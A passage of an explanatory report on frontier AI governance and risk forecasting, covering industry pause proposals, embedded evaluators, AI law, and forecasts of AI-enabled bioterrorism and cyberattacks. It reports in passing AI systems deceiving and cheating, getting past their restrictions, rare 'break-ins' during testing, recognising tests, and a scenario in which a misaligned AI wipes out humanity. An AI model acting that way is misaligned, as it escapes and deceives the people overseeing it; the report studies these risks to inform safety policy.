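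Under his plan, companies would let independent assessors work inside them, then agree with other companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support because they raise legal difficulties. Governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries.

Current models can deceive and cheat, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. People have long asked what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those weaker models to learning human psychology from bacteria.

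Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said pacing didn't mean stopping innovation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but questions whether the industry should police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

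On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. It has moved more than 100 employees from capability work to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

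Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26, however good AI becomes at research. While a new generation takes four months, a two-week wait adds only 12% to the cycle, so Anthropic's experiment will hardly slow development yet. The same wait would matter much more if AI cut the cycle to a month.

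OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It argues for limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants all leading developers to use the same standards, partly because its September pause had made it lose ground to competitors.

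Google DeepMind was releasing Gemini models faster, according to a 29 November Financial Times report cited in *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed this partly to AI's growing role in developing the next models.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that companies can correct themselves, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before the public had the model. In three of the other cases, the company acted after AI systems had got past their restrictions. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the companies learned from it, but they could do so only because their first serious failures were small. Anthropic's November delay was not a response to such a failure, though Amodei might not have been pushing for a slower pace without the summer's incidents.

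All of these pauses were also fairly short. Fear or public pressure can outweigh a few weeks' lost progress, but we can't tell from these cases whether a company would stop for a year while Google carried on.

### Why testing falls behind

A company can pause in time only if its tests reveal the danger early enough. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with capped usage.

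The lack of time matters most for rare behaviour. Claude's break-ins, for example, occurred in about one test run in 23,500. A tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take five weeks at 2,000 runs a day. Five days of testing would give only about a one-in-three chance.

Good tests are also running out, since many leading models now score highly on routine hacking tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of one of these tests, using serious unpublished security flaws. He would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting computing, which is also becoming prohibitively expensive.

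More money would solve some of these problems, but it wouldn't stop models from recognising tests or give testers a right to see the models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary, and he attributes the short testing periods and limited connections to this dependence. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is too late, since a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests.

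### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors could get more time and earlier access if they were embedded in the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The assessors would see how a company trains its models, report incidents and check whether it keeps its safety promises. They could also help with the problem in the game, because Alder is more likely to agree to a joint pause if someone it trusts is inside Birch and can confirm that Birch has stopped.

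The value of AI evaluators depends on their independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have editorial control over their findings, no other significant business with the company they assess, and no payment that depends on what they find. Evaluators still need funding, but the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the field lacks a viable business model, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

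Anthropic has begun working with embedded assessors, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

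These are serious investigations by capable organisations, but the assessors have far less than the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. They can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

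Employees may also be afraid to speak to outside assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed because of how they had communicated with assessors. OpenAI disputes this, but staff who believe it have good reason to say as little as possible.

### The speed of law

Laws could give assessors rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill, but they take years to come into force. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's best model. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, a month before GPT-6 Astra came out. An Illinois law requires audits starting in 2028. If Amodei is right, a group of agents could take over the internet between March and September 2027, before the first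 of these audits.

Voluntary agreements are much faster. President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence less than three weeks after Amodei's September essay. It encourages AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and most of the largest American technology companies supported the idea. But a company that ignores the accord breaks no law, so in the game's terms the accord adds no fine for carrying on.

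Britain has unusually good AI testers but few legal powers over AI companies. In November 2026, the House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology identified ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards (listed in full by SCL, a British organisation for technology lawyers). Most correspond to steps in companies' safety frameworks that no public authority can enforce.

| Step | What the committee found missing or inadequate |
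|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk |
| Testing | Legal powers to access models; independent checks of developers' claims; compulsory safety assessments before high-risk systems go into use |
| Protections | Controls on training, testing and internal use; safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| Stopping | Powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and use |
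| Responding to failures | Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses; liability and compensation; protection for whistleblowers |

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause dangerous training and block releases. Ministers, rather than developers, would decide how much risk is acceptable. The committee also thinks that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and that good safeguards would encourage more businesses to use it.

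Amodei's proposed American law would likewise let authorities block a model that lacked adequate protections. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied with the law. That liability would give companies a reason to address obvious dangers even when the law doesn't require it.

### Could rules come too early?

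Legislators who act quickly may write rules for the wrong technology. Lawfare argues that many state and federal proposals treat AI as static and uniform, so their definitions may not fit later models. It also notes Amodei's view that regulation should spare small companies that aren't working at the frontier.

A sensible measure in OpenAI's proposal could become a bad law. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to share measures including *perplexity*, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. But if a law made it the only threshold, a developer could train a model to hack much better without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and the model would pass. Other companies might then spend their safety budgets on meeting the official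 measure instead of finding out what their models can do.

Early rules can also delay benefits, though how much depends on what they restrict. A ban on releasing a model keeps it from hospitals and researchers as well as criminals. Amodei's proposed waiting period would only stop developers from using a new model to build its successor, so a hospital could use the new model immediately but would wait longer for the next one.

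Legislators can reduce the risk of outdated rules by leaving technical details to a regulator. The British committee proposes that any major change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use should trigger a new assessment. This rule would work even if next year's models were very different from today's. The regulator would need staff who understand those models and enough access to test them. AISI already has the expertise, but its work depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract skilled people.

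## How do forecasters estimate whether safeguards will keep up?

A regulator who has to approve or block a new model needs an estimate of how much harm it could do and how much of that harm its safeguards would prevent. The worst harms, such as an epidemic caused with the help of AI, have not happened, so forecasters have no past cases to count. Instead, they ask well-informed people for probabilities, extend past trends, break attacks into steps, or write detailed stories about the next few years.

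### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* is a probability that someone gives assuming a particular event has happened or a policy is in place. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a flood next year at 2%, but at 0.5% if the town raises its river wall. The difference suggests how much she thinks the wall would help.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods for public decisions of importance, has applied this approach to AI and biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The survey asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change under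 various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do so, but strong safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

If AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus, it adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the safeguards take away 0.85 of them:

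*(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%*

The safeguards therefore remove about 89% of the added risk. This figure comes from comparing the medians of separate questions, so it may not match any individual expert's view.

The safeguards in this scenario are demanding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, frontier models would have to keep their weights closed and have protections against jailbreaks. The major economies would also have to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The forecast doesn't include the chance that governments and companies fail to do these things. If that chance is 80%, the expected risk is

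*0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 1.08%*

and the safeguards remove only 18% of the added risk. The answers also don't show how much each measure would contribute, so a government that passed a screening law but allowed open-weight models couldn't count on most of the benefit.

Even the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% may not be entirely due to the safeguards. A world in which the major economies agree on DNA screening is probably better governed in other ways, and a forecaster may lower her estimate for that reason too. But if she thinks governments would act only after a near miss, she might take the new laws as a sign of danger.

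The median superforecaster gave a baseline of 0.38%, close to the experts' figure, but raised it only to 0.7% if AI matched the virologists. In a more serious scenario, AI helped 10% of non-experts make influenza, produced plausible attack plans, and enabled non-experts to obtain the necessary DNA 90% of the time. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 3% for that scenario, compared with 2.3% for the experts. They seem to have been less worried than the experts about AI doing well on a test, but at least as worried about it giving practical help with an attack.

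The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked almost the same question and again got a median of 0.3%. But a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. A forecaster who started at 0.005% and thought AI multiplied the risk by 100 would still estimate a lower risk than one who started at 1% and thought AI made no difference.

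Parry and colleagues also tied the forecasts to something researchers can measure. They asked people to imagine a trial in which novices with access to AI attempt several laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. The median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices succeeded and 1.3% if half did. The estimated risk rose only about fourfold when the success rate rose tenfold, presumably because an attacker would still face other obstacles. Such forecasts are useful because a real trial can show within months which assumed success rate is closest to the truth.

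The results of both surveys depend on whom the institute asked. It recruited some of the experts for the 2025 study from workshops on AI and biosecurity, and people who attend them may be more worried than other biologists. The superforecasters are a partial check on this, but many of them presumably learned about the subject from those experts' work.

### Extending past trends

Trend extrapolation doesn't require a panel of experts, but it assumes that progress will continue at the same rate as in some past period. For capability, the best-known series is METR's time horizons at a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that these horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026, AISI estimated that METR's horizons at an 80% success rate were doubling every 4.2 months. AISI also found that recent models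 were ahead of the earlier trend on its own hacking tasks.

A forecaster can therefore defend a doubling time of about four months by emphasising recent models, or nearly seven months by using the full history. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the best model today can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 10 hours.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
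| After one year | 80 hours | 33 hours |
| After two years | 640 hours | 108 hours |
| Reaches 160 hours | After 16 months | After 28 months |

If hospitals need two years to prepare for a model that can do 160-hour tasks (about four weeks of expert work), they will finish four months early on the slower trend and eight months late on the faster one. The forecaster's choice of which years to include can therefore determine whether the same plan looks adequate.

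A mistake about today's capability changes the forecasts less than a mistake about the doubling time. If the best model can do 20-hour tasks instead of 10-hour ones, the forecast dates come one doubling earlier, which is four or seven months. A mistake about the doubling time matters more for longer target tasks, because the two forecasts move another three months apart each time the target length doubles.

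METR has also warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so forecasters can't easily check whether the newest models are still on the trend. A model that succeeds half the time may not be good enough for an attacker who gets only one chance. If the horizon at 80% success is a quarter of the horizon at 50%, it is two doublings behind, which gives defenders another 8 to 14 months against that attacker. Defenders don't gain this time against an attacker with thousands of targets, who can tolerate many failures.

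Forecasters have hardly any data series on safeguards to extrapolate. The most striking figure is AISI's finding that the expert time needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse rose 40-fold in six months. That is about 5.3 doublings, or one every five weeks, much faster than any estimate for capability. If this rate were a trend, safeguards would be pulling ahead of capability, but a single measured rise is weak evidence of a trend.

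Forecasting from this figure would be a mistake because it compares only two models, and attackers' methods also improve. A forecaster who used the prompt-injection rates that Bengio and colleagues compiled would conclude instead that safeguards had barely improved. With so few measurements, forecasters can get almost any answer by choosing which safeguard to track.

Comparing dates, as with the adaptation buffer, is more promising than comparing growth rates, because forecasters can measure both the spread of a capability and the progress of repairs in months. To estimate how long hospitals will need to install an update, forecasters would need records of how long earlier updates took. Those records are much easier to produce than a general score for society's defences.

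### Breaking an attack into steps

Forecasters can use trends to estimate when a model will acquire a capability, but not how much harm will follow. To try to estimate the harm, they use risk models that divide an attack into steps and assign a number to each, a method engineers have long used for nuclear power stations. The forecasters then change the numbers that AI or a safeguard would affect.

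*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti considers AI that helps people plan an attack and coaches them in the laboratory, so that another 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza. The table shows his central estimates without and with this AI. The last row is the product of the others.

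| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.044 | 0.0007 → 0.013 |

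Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his totals fit better if it is the share who get through. For the biologists without AI, the calculation is then

*150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000 ≈ 0.006*

attacks a year. Adding the three groups gives about 0.009 attacks a year without AI and 0.069 with it. Righetti assumes that 20% of attacks would develop into an epidemic, so the yearly risk rises from about 0.17% to 1.4%. His own results are 0.15% and about 1.0%, which differ because he ran simulations that drew each input from a range.

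In this calculation, biologists with PhDs account for about 70% of attacks without AI, while science and engineering graduates account for 63% with it. These figures quantify Amodei's worry that AI could spread the necessary skill beyond trained scientists.

In this model, a perfect safeguard on AI systems could only bring the risk back down to 0.17%, the level without AI. DNA screening could reduce it further, because it also stops attackers who never used AI. If the extra screening stopped 90% of the people in each group who would otherwise get through, the risk with AI would be about 0.14%, slightly lower than without AI or the extra screening.

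The weakest estimates are of how many people would attempt a bioterrorist attack. Such attacks are very rare, so Righetti combines historical cases, comparisons from other fields, interviews and survey data. If the true share of people were ten times lower in every group, the final risk would be too. His 90% range for the risk with AI is 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end equals his central estimate without AI.

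Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave somewhat lower medians, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. These are close to the Forecasting Research Institute's results, but the two projects are not independent. Righetti is also an author of the institute's 2025 study, and the institute helped run the survey for his report, so the projects probably share many assumptions.

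Cyberattacks give risk modellers much more experience to draw on. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. In each one, the expected yearly damage is

*attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as large, because the factors multiply. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. An AI system that helps a little with every step can therefore be more dangerous than one that helps a lot with only one. For example, if an attack has five steps that each work half the time, it succeeds 3.1% of the time.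 Raising a single step to 90% would increase that to 5.6%, but raising all five to 60% would increase it to 7.8%.

To estimate how AI changes these numbers, the researchers used two hacking benchmarks. They described the hardest task that a hypothetical AI system could complete, then asked experts how such a system would help an attacker at each stage. They found no suitable benchmark for persuading or deceiving people, so they had to use hacking scores even for phishing.

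In seven of the nine models, the AI available in 2025 increased the expected damage, and no single factor was the main reason across all of them. But Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single attack, so the panel covered only one of the nine models. To cover all nine, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

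For the attack that both Claude and human experts assessed, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But Claude often gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as Claude's. In two other models, Claude's answers implied that AI would reduce the damage. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude's view that current AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to Claude giving narrower ranges than those used for the baseline. Narrowing a range that has a long upper tail lowers its average, so some of the apparent reduction came from how Claude expressed its uncertainty.

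*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on these methods still wanted to find out whether AI could replace human experts, who are scarce and expensive. Comparing AI estimates with those of experts would be only a limited test, because groups of experts also disagree with each other and nobody has solved the problem of checking their estimates against reality.

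For the question of safeguards, the most important limitation is that Murray and colleagues assume attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, by jailbreaking a closed model or altering an open-weight one. Their models estimate the danger if a model's safeguards fail, not how often they will. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add a multiplier for how the developer releases the model:

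*added harm = multiplier × added harm with ordinary public access*

Suppose a model would cause an extra $10 billion of damage a year if anyone could use it through its developer's service. If restricting access to vetted users has a multiplier of 0.2, the damage falls to $2 billion. If releasing the weights has a multiplier of 3, it rises to $30 billion. These multipliers are invented, and the ones forecasters use are hardly better established. Anterola and colleagues describe theirs as illustrative assumptions and say their evidence is weakest on how much release conditions matter, which is the part of their estimate that represents safeguards.

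The size of the existing problem is also uncertain. The same paper uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), while victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI increased cybercrime by 5%, the extra damage would be $25 billion by the global estimate but about $0.8 billion by the FBI's figure. The paper sets no numerical threshold for biology, on the grounds that the evidence was too thin. Righetti's ranges can inform a debate, but they are so wide that it would be hard to make a company stop work because of them.

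Attackers can also switch routes when defenders block one. If they have a 10% chance of getting into a network by deceiving an employee and a separate 10% chance through a software flaw, trying both gives them a 19% chance. Perfect employee training would reduce this only to 10%, and attackers would probably then put more effort into finding flaws. A model that includes only the deception route would show the training eliminating the risk.

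The number of steps can also bias the result. In his work on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final estimate. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%. But he also warns that too few premises can hide how many things have to happen. A model with explicit steps still has an advantage over a single guess, because two people who disagree about the total can find the step where they differ and look for evidence about it.

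### Scenarios and stated markers

Risk models usually assume that the rest of the world stays the same when a single AI system is introduced, but companies, governments and AI systems all react to one another. Forecasters write scenarios to try to capture these reactions. The best-known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research.

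By autumn 2027 in the story, these systems have made OpenBrain's research about 50 times as fast, and staff find evidence that the best one is misaligned. The company's leaders must decide whether to continue while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending they continue, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other they go back to weaker systems, bring in outside researchers and build successors whose reasoning people can follow.

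Safety depends on speed in this scenario because people still need time to understand what they have built. At 50 times the earlier pace, a week of research produces about a year's worth of progress, so a six-week safety review has to cover what would have been almost six years of development at the earlier pace. If shortages of computing power or slow experiments limited the speed-up to five times, the same review would have to cover only 30 weeks' worth. Much of the disagreement about whether this kind of scenario is realistic is therefore about the bottlenecks that Amodei and Mowshowitz discuss.

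A scenario with specific dates also lets readers check its early predictions before the ending is due. *AI 2027*, for example, describes an AI system in late 2025 that could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts as evidence comes in, and in April 2026 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

But most of these markers concern capability. If AI learns to write software on schedule, that supports the scenario's timetable but is little evidence of whether a misaligned system would go undetected or whether leaders would ignore warnings about it. To test the safety claims better, forecasters would also need markers for safeguards. For example, they could state how often they expect outside assessors to find a flaw that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model, or how many months they expect a developer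 to need to fix a serious alignment problem.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten independent developments, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The two endings of *AI 2027* are therefore more useful for finding the decisions that matter than for estimating the chance of disaster. They may also draw attention away from less dramatic outcomes, such as a long series of damaging accidents that never quite leads to a pause.

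### Estimating very small probabilities

Most of the biological risks in these forecasts are below 5% a year, and *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that forecasting works best for events with probabilities of roughly 5% to 95%. Few people have a feeling for the tenfold difference between 0.3% and 0.03%. Officials may also treat a low figure as zero. The paper gives the example of decision-makers who are given a 3% forecast and assume the event won't happen.

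The usual ways of scoring forecasts do little to correct this. A common score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. If a disaster really has a 1% chance each year, someone who always says 1% will average 0.0099 over the long run, only slightly better than the 0.0100 of someone who always says it is impossible.

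Waiting for events doesn't help much either. Suppose one expert thinks the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would hardly surprise either of them, since even the more worried expert would put the chance of that at 86%. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to make the lower estimate look 20 times as likely as the higher one, and AI would change the risk long before then.

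Researchers can at least question experts more carefully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the cyber models, uses a four-step procedure intended to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies within the range. In the cyber study, the experts then discussed their reasons and answered again. Discussion can expose simple mistakes. For example, one expert estimated a risk factor with AI at a third of its baseline, apparently from overlooking the baseline. However, discussion can't establish whether a view the whole group shares is correct.

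Combining estimates is also difficult because the average can be much higher than the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, and the average is what matters for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Righetti's central estimate is about 1%, but his range extends to 13%, so his average is probably well above 1%. However, a single extreme answer can distort an average. In a survey of 77 people, one person who answered 50% would add 0.65 percentage points to the average, more than twice the median that Parry and colleagues found.

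When a calculation gives an extremely small risk, the calculation itself may be the main source of danger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also has to include the chance that it isn't:

*P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)*

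Suppose a developer calculates that its safeguards leave a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong, perhaps because safeguards it treated as independent share a weakness. If the risk is one in a thousand when the calculation is wrong, the total probability is about 11 in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. The same doubt makes much less difference to an estimate of 1%. A company that claims its residual risk is tiny therefore needs much stronger evidence for its reasoning than one that reports a moderate risk.

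Forecasters seem to agree more when they have past cases to count. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about 170 superforecasters and experts debated long-run threats to humanity. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The gap was smallest for natural pathogens, where the medians were 1% and 0.85%. There have been many natural pandemics, but no known pandemic was engineered by a terrorist. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) still uses the tournament's estimates of future biological catastrophes because they are probably the best available.

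The remaining disagreement is large enough to change what governments should do. If each epidemic killed at least 100,000 people, reducing the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would save an average of at least 850 lives a year. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so this reduction would be worth at least $8.5 billion a year. For someone whose baseline is 0.005% instead of 0.3%, the same proportional reduction would save about 14 lives a year, worth roughly $140 million. Safeguards that cost $1 billion a year would therefore be worth far more than they cost under the first estimate, but far less under the second.

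## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Nobody can yet check whether the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is closer to 0.005% or 0.3%, but some of forecasters' short-term predictions about AI can now be checked. Forecasters have often expected AI to pass difficult tests later than it did. In the one large trial of whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, they expected AI to help far more than it did.

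### Tests that AI passed early

The 2025 survey on AI and biological weapons asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, months after the survey.

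This mistake affects the risk estimates too. The median expert had said that the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after o3 had matched them, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups may simply have held different views, but people may also raise their estimates less than they say they will. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s and is asked to imagine it happening in 2026 may picture a world in which AI has advanced quickly at everything, whereas o3 only passed a test.

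The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, it asked them to forecast the top AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

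That looks like an error of about five years, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each problem would get at least five right about one time in six. The experts were too pessimistic, but perhaps by less than five years of progress.

In April 2026, the panel forecast how far METR's time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

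Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. That is close to METR's trend since 2019 and much slower than its trend since 2024, so the forecasters may have given too much weight to older models. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and a forecast made a month after its release might have looked better.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

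In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do biology experiments, which is different from answering questions about them. They ran the trial for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, with 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

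Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous biological questions. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

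AI did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the people who had it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier on average. A larger share of them also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

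The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on the core tasks, because so few people completed them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a true increase from 6.6% to about 12%, and even for an increase to about 17%, only a 73% chance.

The result is also an imperfect guide to what an attacker could do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks and separated them from one another. But a determined attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks and might be better at using AI.

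It is unclear how much the result would change with better models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. But the models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

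In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) present an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations with AI. They conclude that wrong advice was common, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Those models might help novices much more if wrong advice was the main problem, but might not if the main problem was a lack of hands-on skill.

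Only another trial could settle this, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. In November 2026, OpenAI released a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The benchmark tests how well AI agents interpret experimental data, but it doesn't measure whether a beginner can use their advice.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

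Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Completed the core tasks without AI | Completed them with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The biosecurity experts came between the superforecasters and the virologists. If the overall forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded. Only four did, which bad luck can't plausibly explain. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for beginners. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups could be partly due to chance.

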